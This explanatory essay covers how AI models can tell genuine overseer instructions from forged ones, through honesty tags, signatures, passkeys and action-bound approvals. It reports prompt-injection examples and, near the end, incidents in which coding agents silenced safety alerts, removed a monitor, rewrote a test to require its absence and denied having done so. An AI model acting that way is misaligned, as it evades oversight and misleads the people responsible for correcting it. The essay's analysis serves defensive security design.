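When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask before it does anything with serious consequences. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article about productivity. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the last line. In another example, the user tells the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Although the user gave the page authority,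 the model should still stop and ask. In both cases, the model has to judge the source by what the text requests.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026, and explained the latest changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with an earlier version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In the new version, OpenAI lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks and instructs models to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. OpenAI warns that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

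*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equivalent guidance for Anthropic's Claude models. Claude should assume by default that nobody from Anthropic is taking part in the conversation, and it should distrust any message that claims the company's authority without proof. If text in a user's message claims to come from Anthropic, Claude should normally trust it no more than the user's own words. Because trust depends on a person's role in the conversation rather than on their employer, an Anthropic employee who writes the instructions for an application counts as an operator, Anthropic's term for a business or developer that builds on Claude.

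Anthropic allows Claude to be less wary of unverified text that asks it to be more cautious. Suppose an operator permits swearing, but a note in a user's message, supposedly from the operator, asks Claude to stop. Claude can comply without checking who wrote the note, because it would also stop swearing if the user asked. The user therefore gains nothing by impersonating the operator.

An order to stop work is harder to classify. Anthropic wants Claude to obey a request to pause if it genuinely comes from the company, and notes that stopping is rarely harmful. But an intruder would be glad to stop an AI system that watches a network for intruders. If a fraction p of such orders are genuine, obeying an unverified one is the better choice when

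harm of ignoring a genuine order / harm of a needless stop > (1 − p) / p

If only one stop order in ten is genuine, obeying an unverified order is worthwhile only when ignoring a genuine one would do more than nine times the harm of a needless stop. That is plausible for a model in the middle of deleting files, but it may not be true for the network monitor, so the runtime should check the sender's key there.

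Agents do not always follow guidance of this kind. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could use email, the chat service Discord, files and a command line. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to impersonation. The eleven case studies included leaked information, destructive commands and the partial takeover of a system. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that impersonation can work but not how often it does.

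### Honesty strings and honesty tags

Overseers may also need a model to believe them. For example, a company might offer a model computing time in exchange for an honest account of its goals. But developers routinely test models in invented situations, so the model has good reason to suspect the offer is another test.

Lukas Finnveden proposed an "honesty string" in *Being honest with AIs*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A company would choose a string of characters and promise never to lie to a model when that string is present. By default, it would filter the string out of customers' inputs. Customers who want to prove their honesty could get permission to use the string if they let the company audit their requests for lies.

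Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), published in May as a rough note for discussion, turns the idea into rules a company could adopt. The company would put a pair of honesty tags around a statement and promise honesty only for the words between them.

- Only designated administrators may use the tags, and they should use them rarely.
- The security team filters the tags out of inputs from customers and from internal tools. It also filters out similar strings, especially if the model might confuse them with the real tags.
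- Staff log every use they know of, authorised or not. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report on whether the company followed the policy.
- Training teaches the model what the tags mean and how to tell them from near copies. The company may not teach it to trust a false tag.

The draft makes two exceptions. One covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. People will discuss the tags online and sometimes put false statements between them. The company leaves such text in so that the model learns accurately how people discuss the tags. It also promises not to remove evidence of its own violations.

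The other exception covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a model has to withstand every possible input and the company cannot filter out the tags, testers may put lies between them, but only after the company has trained that model not to take the tags as a sign of truth. A company cannot both test a model on every plausible kind of lie and keep a way of being believed by that model. Finnveden accepts a similar tradeoff in his own proposal.

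### The tag as a protocol

An honesty tag works like a reusable password that is valid for any message. A message authentication code (MAC) for "stop job 7" does not verify for "stop job 8", but the honesty tags around those two orders would be identical. Anyone who has seen the tags once and can get them past the filter can put them around any message.

True statements can also mislead when somebody replays them. Suppose an administrator truthfully tells a model in March, "No test is running on this server." By June a test is running, but a recording of the statement still carries genuine tags. The statement might have been false even in March if somebody had played it to a copy of the model on a different server. Administrators can limit the risk from replays by including the date, the sender and the addressee in each statement, as Abadi recommended doing with names. Including these details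 does not hinder a forger, who can write a new date.

The security of the scheme therefore depends almost entirely on the filter, which has to cover every path into the model. A customer could put the tags in a message, a file, a web page that the model will read, or a picture of text, or split them between two inputs that the software later joins. An administrator could also accidentally let in a false claim by pasting someone else's text between the tags without checking it.

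Forethought mentions a design that would close most of these paths. A model processes text as numbered tokens. Ordinary text might use the numbers up to 100,000, for example, while the company reserves 100,001 for the opening tag. If the software that converts customers' text never produces 100,001, the model receives only ordinary tokens when a customer types the tag's name. The reserved token then acts as a second channel that can carry only one symbol. It gives no protection once outsiders have the weights, because anyone who runs the model can insert any token. Where enforcement is weak, Forethought wants the company to train its models to recognise that weakness.

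The filter also has to be stricter when lies are common. For example, a model might receive 1,000 offers that appear to come from its developer, of which one is sincere and carries the tags and the other 999 are tests or frauds.

| Share of false offers that carry the tags | Chance that a tagged offer is sincere |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The company's own tests can make the tags as unreliable as an attacker's messages can. If its researchers put the tags in just one false offer in a thousand, a model that knew this would be right at most half the time when it trusted the tags.

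### Whether to publish the tags

Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them gives models more evidence that the policy is real, because they can find the same tags in public discussion. It also makes it more likely that someone will use the tags to lie, although they would still have to get around the filter. Finnveden favours publication because a model could then recognise the string from its training data, and he expects the filter to deal with misuse.

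Keeping the tags secret provides a second barrier, because an attacker who finds a gap in the filter must also find out what to send through it. But the secret would be hard to keep. The administrators know it, the filter's settings contain it, and every model has learned it. A customer might get a model to reveal it, just as she might extract a password from a model's context. Changing the tags after a leak would also be difficult, because the company would have to teach its models the new ones.

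A company could publish only a hash of the tags, so that outsiders could later confirm which ones it had been using. Forethought points out that a model can't easily compute the hash without a tool, and the company could fake the tool's output. A company that uses a reserved token instead can publish the token's name with little risk, because customers who know the name still can't produce the token.

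### Checking a signature instead

People often suggest replacing the string with cryptography. The model would know a public key and trust only messages signed with the matching private key. Finnveden knew of no scheme that would let a language model check a signature in its forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next token. The model would have to call a tool, and the tool's answer would come back as another input. He guessed that protecting the tool from tampering would be about as hard as protecting the filter, though he did not rule out a cleverer method.

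His comparison holds for an attacker inside the company, but it undersells signatures against one outside:

| Who is trying to deceive the model | With honesty tags | With a signature that a tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who has found a gap in the filter | Can send any statement | Can only resend old signed messages |
| An employee who can edit inputs and tool results | Can send any statement | Can fake the tool's answer |
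| A dishonest administrator | Can send any statement | Can sign any statement, but the signature shows whose key it was |

Signatures also leave better records than tags. Years later, an auditor can verify that the holder of a key signed the exact text of a message. To rely on a log of tag uses, the auditor has to trust the people who kept it.

The two methods work well together. The runtime can check the overseer's signature, the date and the addressee before the text reaches the model, and insert the reserved token only if all three are correct. Administrators then never handle the token. If one of them leaves, the company can cancel that person's key without retraining the model.

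Research has shown that a neural network's own weights can check a digital signature, so in principle the model does not need a separate tool. Such a model could reject a forged order from a dishonest API router, which can rewrite the model's inputs and tool results but not its weights. The model would still be vulnerable to replay of an old signed order. The usual defence, a fresh random number, helps less here because the runtime supplies the model's random choices and the model may remember nothing from earlier conversations. Someone who controls the runtime can repeat the earlier choices and present the old signature again.

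A check inside the weights could also lock out the overseers. If they lose the private key, a model that follows only signed orders will stop following theirs, and they would have to retrain it or switch off the machine. Finnveden expects that customers with permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on their own data, could probably train away any protection of this kind.

### A host that controls everything

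The host is whoever runs the model, which may be its developer, a cloud company or a thief with copied weights. A general argument suggests that no protocol can protect a model from its host:

1. A model's output depends on its weights, its inputs and the random numbers that the runtime uses to choose among likely words.
2. When the model verifies something, it either does so by computing with these or calls a tool, whose answer becomes another input.
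3. The host controls the weights, the inputs, the tools and the random numbers.
4. The host can therefore make any verification succeed, no matter who is really giving the orders.

The first premise describes how the software works. It still holds if the model has a camera, because the host can replace the pictures. The second premise adds only that verifying is one of the things the software does.

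The third premise depends on the host controlling the weights as well as the inputs and tools. Suppose the model checks signatures against an outside auditor's public key, which is stored in its weights. A host that controls only the inputs and tools cannot forge the auditor's signature and can only replay old messages or withhold new ones. If the host can also edit the weights, it can replace the auditor's key with its own. The model could not detect the replacement by remembering the original key, because that memory would also be in the weights.

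The edited model is the one that acts on the orders, even if it counts as a different model and the host has therefore not deceived the original.

The conclusion is about what a host could do, which may be very different from what most hosts do. When the overseer and the host belong to the same organisation, they mainly need protection from outsiders, and a runtime that checks signatures provides it. The argument matters more when their interests conflict. For example, a thief who runs stolen weights can pose as the developer and disable any check the developer built in. The argument also matters when a model is evaluating an offer from its own developer, because the developer is usually best placed to fake the evidence.

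### Making deception expensive

A model may have good reason to trust its host without being certain, if lying would have serious consequences for the host. Public commitments are the easiest way to create such consequences. If a company announces an honesty policy, people will argue about it online, and those arguments will enter the training data of later models. Finnveden thinks a capable model might recognise the discussion as genuine because nobody could plausibly have faked so much of it. Forethought would supplement this evidence with internal messages, program code and logs of when administrators used the tags.

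Letting the model browse the internet makes faking even harder, because a deceiver would have to keep pausing the model to invent a page for each query. This is laborious but possible, and it gets easier as AI systems get better at writing convincing pages. Forethought concedes that, in one way or another, developers have selected all the information a model has seen. Even a genuine discussion shows only that the company made a promise, which does not bind a thief and which the company may no longer be keeping.

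A record of kept promises would be better evidence, but only a small one exists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, ran an experiment in which Claude could accept a deal to reveal that it disagreed with its training. Finnveden reports that the experimenters kept their main commitments to the model. But the prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, so Claude was arguably deceived about the context of the deal. Finnveden recommends that future experiments include a disclaimer that these commitments will be kept, though other information may be inaccurate.

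Outside witnesses could check whether a company keeps its word. Forethought's draft provides some of this checking through published quarterly reports and whistleblower protection, but the company designates the compliance officer. An independent auditor with access to the logs would be harder to pressure, but the auditor's findings would still reach the model through the host, who could withhold them. Witnesses are therefore more useful for deterring a company that fears exposure than for informing a model when it has to decide.

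Hardware held by a third party weakens the third premise. Suppose an auditor keeps the machine that runs the model, checks signatures there, and uses attestation to show others which software is running. The company then cannot change the model's inputs or weights without the auditor's help, so it can no longer deceive the model alone. The model still depends on somebody's honesty, because the auditor and the maker of the hardware have in effect become part of the host.

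This protects the model only if nobody can run another copy of it elsewhere. Companies will usually keep a copy, and Forethought's draft would require them to save the weights of every deployed model so that they could later compensate the model for any harm. A company could run that copy on its own servers, change any key stored in the weights, and tell the copy it was running in the auditor's building. Both copies would receive the same text and the same successful checks, so neither could tell which of them was in the auditor's building.

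## From a verified channel to an approved action

Suppose the overseer and the AI system have exchanged keys safely, and the runtime checks every signature. The AI system writes, "Job 7 has finished. May I clean up?" and the overseer replies "yes". Her signature shows that the holder of her key sent the word "yes", but not whether she meant to approve deleting only the temporary files or the backups too.

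Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, warns against treating a successful fingerprint or face match as an approval. Somebody could replay a stored sample, so a match alone does not establish that the person was there. Even if she was, she may not have decided to send this file to that recipient. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, describe the same problem in office software. An employee logs in correctly and has the right permissions, but the agent working for her follows an instruction hidden in a document. The resulting action passes the identity check, although she never asked for it.

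### The model from payment law

European payment law already ties a person's approval to one action. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank that applies strong authentication to a remote payment to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and a change to either makes it invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

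Suppose a customer agrees to send €100 to Anna, and the customer's banking app computes the code 640 218 from the amount, the payee and a secret key. If malware changes the amount to €1,000 or the payee to Ben, the bank expects a different code and refuses the payment. The bank must not accept a code twice, so nobody can reuse 640 218 to send Anna another €100. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen, because malware could otherwise display "€100 to Anna" while the app computed a code for Ben.

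An organisation could apply the same rules to an AI system's actions:

| Rule for payments | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The payer sees the amount and payee | The overseer sees the action and what it affects |
| A change to either voids the code | A change to the action voids the approval |
| The bank accepts a code once | One approval allows one execution |
| The bank protects what the payer sees | The AI system cannot edit the request on the screen |

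Payments are an easy case because the amount and the payee are most of what matters, whereas a request to run a script may involve hundreds of lines. Payments raise the same difficulty when a company pays many people at once. Under payment law, one code then covers the total and the list of payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, such a list might contain thousands of account numbers. The code still detects any change to the list, but the person approving it is unlikely to have read every entry.

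### Seeing what you sign

The text a person reads must mean the same as the data her key signs, a general requirement that cryptographers call "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody can meet this requirement literally, because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits. For example, an order dated 03/04/2027 means 3 April to a reader in London and 4 March to one in New York. Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, add that a signature is only as secure as the platform that produces it. A fault in the platform can make a person liable for something she never agreed to, or release her from a commitment she made.

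The meaning of an order can also change while its words stay the same. Suppose the overseer approves "delete backups older than 30 days" on Friday, and the AI system carries it out on Monday. Her signature still matches, but the order now covers three more days of backups. Software can prevent this by including the exact list of files in the data she signs. But she won't read a list of 4,000 files, so she needs a summary that trusted software computes from the list itself, such as the number of files, their folder and the date of the newest.

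### How a passkey works

A passkey is a key pair that a phone, laptop or security key creates for one website. The device that holds it is called an authenticator. Websites use passkeys through WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version, *Web Authentication* Level 3, became a full W3C Recommendation on 25 August 2026.

Suppose the overseer has registered a passkey with the website from which her organisation controls its AI systems. She logs in like this:

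1. The site sends a random challenge, which should be at least 16 bytes long.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the site it is actually connected to, and hashes the result.
3. She touches the authenticator, or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own, including a signature counter and a record of what she did in step 3.
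5. The site verifies the signature with the public key it stored at registration, and checks the challenge and the address.

Nobody has to read, type or compare a key. A fake site gains nothing by relaying the challenge, because the browser supplies the fake site's own address and the authenticator has no passkey for it.

W3C defines user consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", but the authenticator can record only a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. It also can't tell two people apart if both have enrolled their fingerprints on the same device.

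### Whether passkeys make short codes obsolete

Passkeys make comparing six digits out of date for everyday logins, but the passkey's public key still has to reach the site safely the first time. W3C promises protection against man-in-the-middle attacks only if registration was secure. An attacker who controls that first connection can register her own public key in place of the overseer's. Attestation may show what kind of authenticator made the key, but not that it belongs to the overseer. As in other man-in-the-middle attacks, the attacker must then tamper with every later login or risk discovery.

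One of W3C's examples solves this with a short secret. An employer mails a security key that already holds a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately, for instance by text message. An attacker would have to intercept both the key and the PIN.

People also lose their devices. WebAuthn has no protocol for backing up private keys, although some vendors copy passkeys between a user's devices. W3C advises sites to let each user register several passkeys, so that an overseer who loses her phone can log in with a security key and enrol a new phone. If she loses all her registered devices, she needs another authenticated first contact. If the organisation relies on an emailed link for this, anyone who can read her email can impersonate her. A random code that she collects in person and uses within ten minutes would be much safer, if the software uses it in a password-authenticated key exchange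 (PAKE).

The weaknesses announced in December 2026 could force many people to re-enrol at once. Two of WebAuthn's signature schemes use the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. An organisation can use its old passkeys to enrol new ones only while nobody can forge the old signatures. Once someone can forge them, every overseer needs a new first contact.

A passkey also works in only one direction, identifying the overseer to a website. To identify the other end of the connection, she has only the site's web certificate, which names a domain and not an AI system. She could still use a short authentication string (SAS) to check the AI system's own key.

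The other gap is that most security keys have no screen to show the overseer what is being signed. The authenticator signs the browser's data but, in W3C's words, is "otherwise not interested in its contents". If a site puts the hash of "stop job 7" into the challenge, the signature covers that order, but the overseer has to trust the web page and the browser to display it correctly.

The first version of WebAuthn had an optional feature that let an authenticator display the text of a transaction. W3C later dropped it, which Rusnak (2021) called a great shame because security keys with screens already existed. Lindemann (2024) noted that users had no standard way to see and approve anything other than a payment. His *Revised txAuthSimple extension* proposed a new version in which either the browser or the authenticator could show the text, and the signed result would indicate which one had.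 A contributor closed the draft, rlin1's *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* (2025), in April 2025.

Payments have their own standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, in which the browser shows the payment details and the authenticator signs them. W3C presents it as a way to meet Europe's dynamic-linking rule. Chrome and Edge already supported it in 2023, but W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) was still a draft in July.

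### The Agent Authenticator

An AI agent can't use a passkey itself, because each use requires a human gesture. Most agents rely on access tokens instead, and anyone who copies a token can use it from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, 53% of which relied on fixed keys or tokens. In 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

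Ganesan proposes a separate program, the Agent Authenticator, that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware where the model cannot reach them. The overseer first signs a mandate, which states what the agent may do. She signs it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. A mandate for a maintenance agent might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The maintenance agent's public key |
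| Service | The job scheduler |
| Allowed without asking | Read job status, pause jobs |
| Needs fresh approval | Delete files |
| May pass on to other agents | Reading job status |
| Expires | Friday at 18:00 |

If the agent asks to read a job's status, the Agent Authenticator signs the request on the strength of the mandate alone. A deletion takes more steps:

1. The agent asks to delete the old copies of job 7.
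2. The runtime reads the destination's address from the encrypted connection it has open. The model cannot supply or change this address.
3. The Agent Authenticator checks the mandate, then puts the action, the destination, a fresh challenge from the job scheduler, a counter and the mandate's hash into one record.
4. It sends a summary of the action to the overseer's phone, and her passkey signs the hash of the record.
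5. The job scheduler checks the signatures and the record, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

Her approval is therefore valid only for job 7, and the agent can't use it twice, because the job scheduler accepts each challenge only once. In step 2, the runtime does what the browser does with a passkey. A web page might persuade the model to send data to a stranger's server, but the agent has no key for that server. The agent could still misuse the job scheduler within the limits of the mandate.

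Each record also shows whether a person approved that specific action or the agent acted within its mandate. Gervais argues for the same distinction, because a company might otherwise describe an action as human-approved when someone had only signed a policy allowing it months before.

The design has no full implementation. Ganesan reports no measurements of how well it works or how easy it is to use, and the security analysis is informal. On a laptop, the Agent Authenticator must also identify the program requesting a signature. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove that program's identity, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check.

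Weng and colleagues have built a prototype of a stricter design, in which an employee signs a sequence of instructions in advance and the software releases them one at a time. Each instruction contains the hash of the next, so a signature on the first fixes the content and order of them all. For a monthly report, the steps might be to read the accounts, calculate the totals and email the result to the finance director. The software blocks any attempt to email someone else or to send the email before the totals are ready. In tests with hidden malicious instructions, the prototype reduced successful attacks to nearly zero. But somebody has to know the steps beforehand, and Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their tools freely as they work.

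### Who writes the request, and who reads it

An approval tied to the exact action protects the overseer only if the request on her phone describes that action. Gervais recommends generating the description from the same data that the software will execute. The agent can add its reasons but cannot change the description. In October 2026, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* that approvers were far better at refusing harmful requests when trusted software, not the agent, wrote the request. Their approvers were language models or simulated people, so the result does not show how often a human overseer would notice a problem.

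People who receive too many requests may start approving them out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Gervais, NIST's current guidelines no longer accept login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing the codes. An SAS is vulnerable to the same mistake.

I don't know of a good figure for how often overseers approve an agent's requests without reading them. Ganesan says the question needs user studies, and Kodathala and colleagues did not test any people. The error rates for comparing codes are a poor substitute, because an overseer also has to judge whether an action is sensible.

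Even without that figure, simple arithmetic supports asking less often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 20 of them risky because they are hard to reverse, and the overseer has time to read 20 requests properly. If the software asks about everything and she picks her 20 at random, she will see two of the risky ones on average. If it asks only about the risky actions, she can read them all. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly, because she will never see a risky action that the mandate treats as routine. Gervais would require fresh approval for actions that are hard to reverse, send data or money outside the organisation, or widen the agent's own permissions.

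Payment law makes similar exceptions. A customer needs strong authentication to add someone to a list of trusted payees, but the bank may then let her pay them without it. Banks may also skip it for remote payments of up to €30, provided they limit either the running total to €100 or the number of consecutive payments to five. An agent's mandate needs running limits too. If an agent may delete ten files at a time without asking, and nothing counts the total, it can delete a thousand files in a hundred steps.

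### Authentic instructions that agents misread

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. The agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission", OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Nobody had forged an instruction in either case.

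In the first case described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from feedback in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the second emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording but alerted no one. In its report to the researcher, the first agent mentioned only that it had not sent any messages.

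In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user later asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it had not. OpenAI discovered this case on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

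The agent misread the scope of the instruction not to post in Slack. The instruction was authentic and reached the agent unaltered, so a better check of the researcher's identity would have changed nothing.

OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem but probably not the second. A limit enforced by software outside the model should help with both, so an organisation can set one without waiting for an explanation.

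The problem also occurs outside OpenAI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have such cases in about 19 of them.

A mandate that permits only listed actions could have helped in the first case, because a ban on posting in Slack would not have given the agent permission to change who receives alerts. In the second case, Ganesan's rule that an agent can pass on only part of its own authority might have stopped the agent from weakening the instruction "never disable the monitor". But the rule works only on permissions that software can compare, and this instruction was written in ordinary language.

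The Agent Authenticator would also not have detected the edit itself if the agent worked on local files, because editing them requires no credential. It would first have detected the change when the agent sent the code to a shared server, and a mandate to update that code would probably have allowed it. Even a fresh approval might not have helped. Its hash would have covered the whole change, including the removal of the monitor, but a summary such as "copies the serving code from the reference version" would have been accurate without mentioning that removal.

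Trusted software therefore has to look for changes to monitoring and either block them or put them at the top of the request. OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent, and has updated the reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI has also seen agents start new deployments with monitoring turned off, and plans to automatically shut down any workload that does not meet its monitoring requirements.
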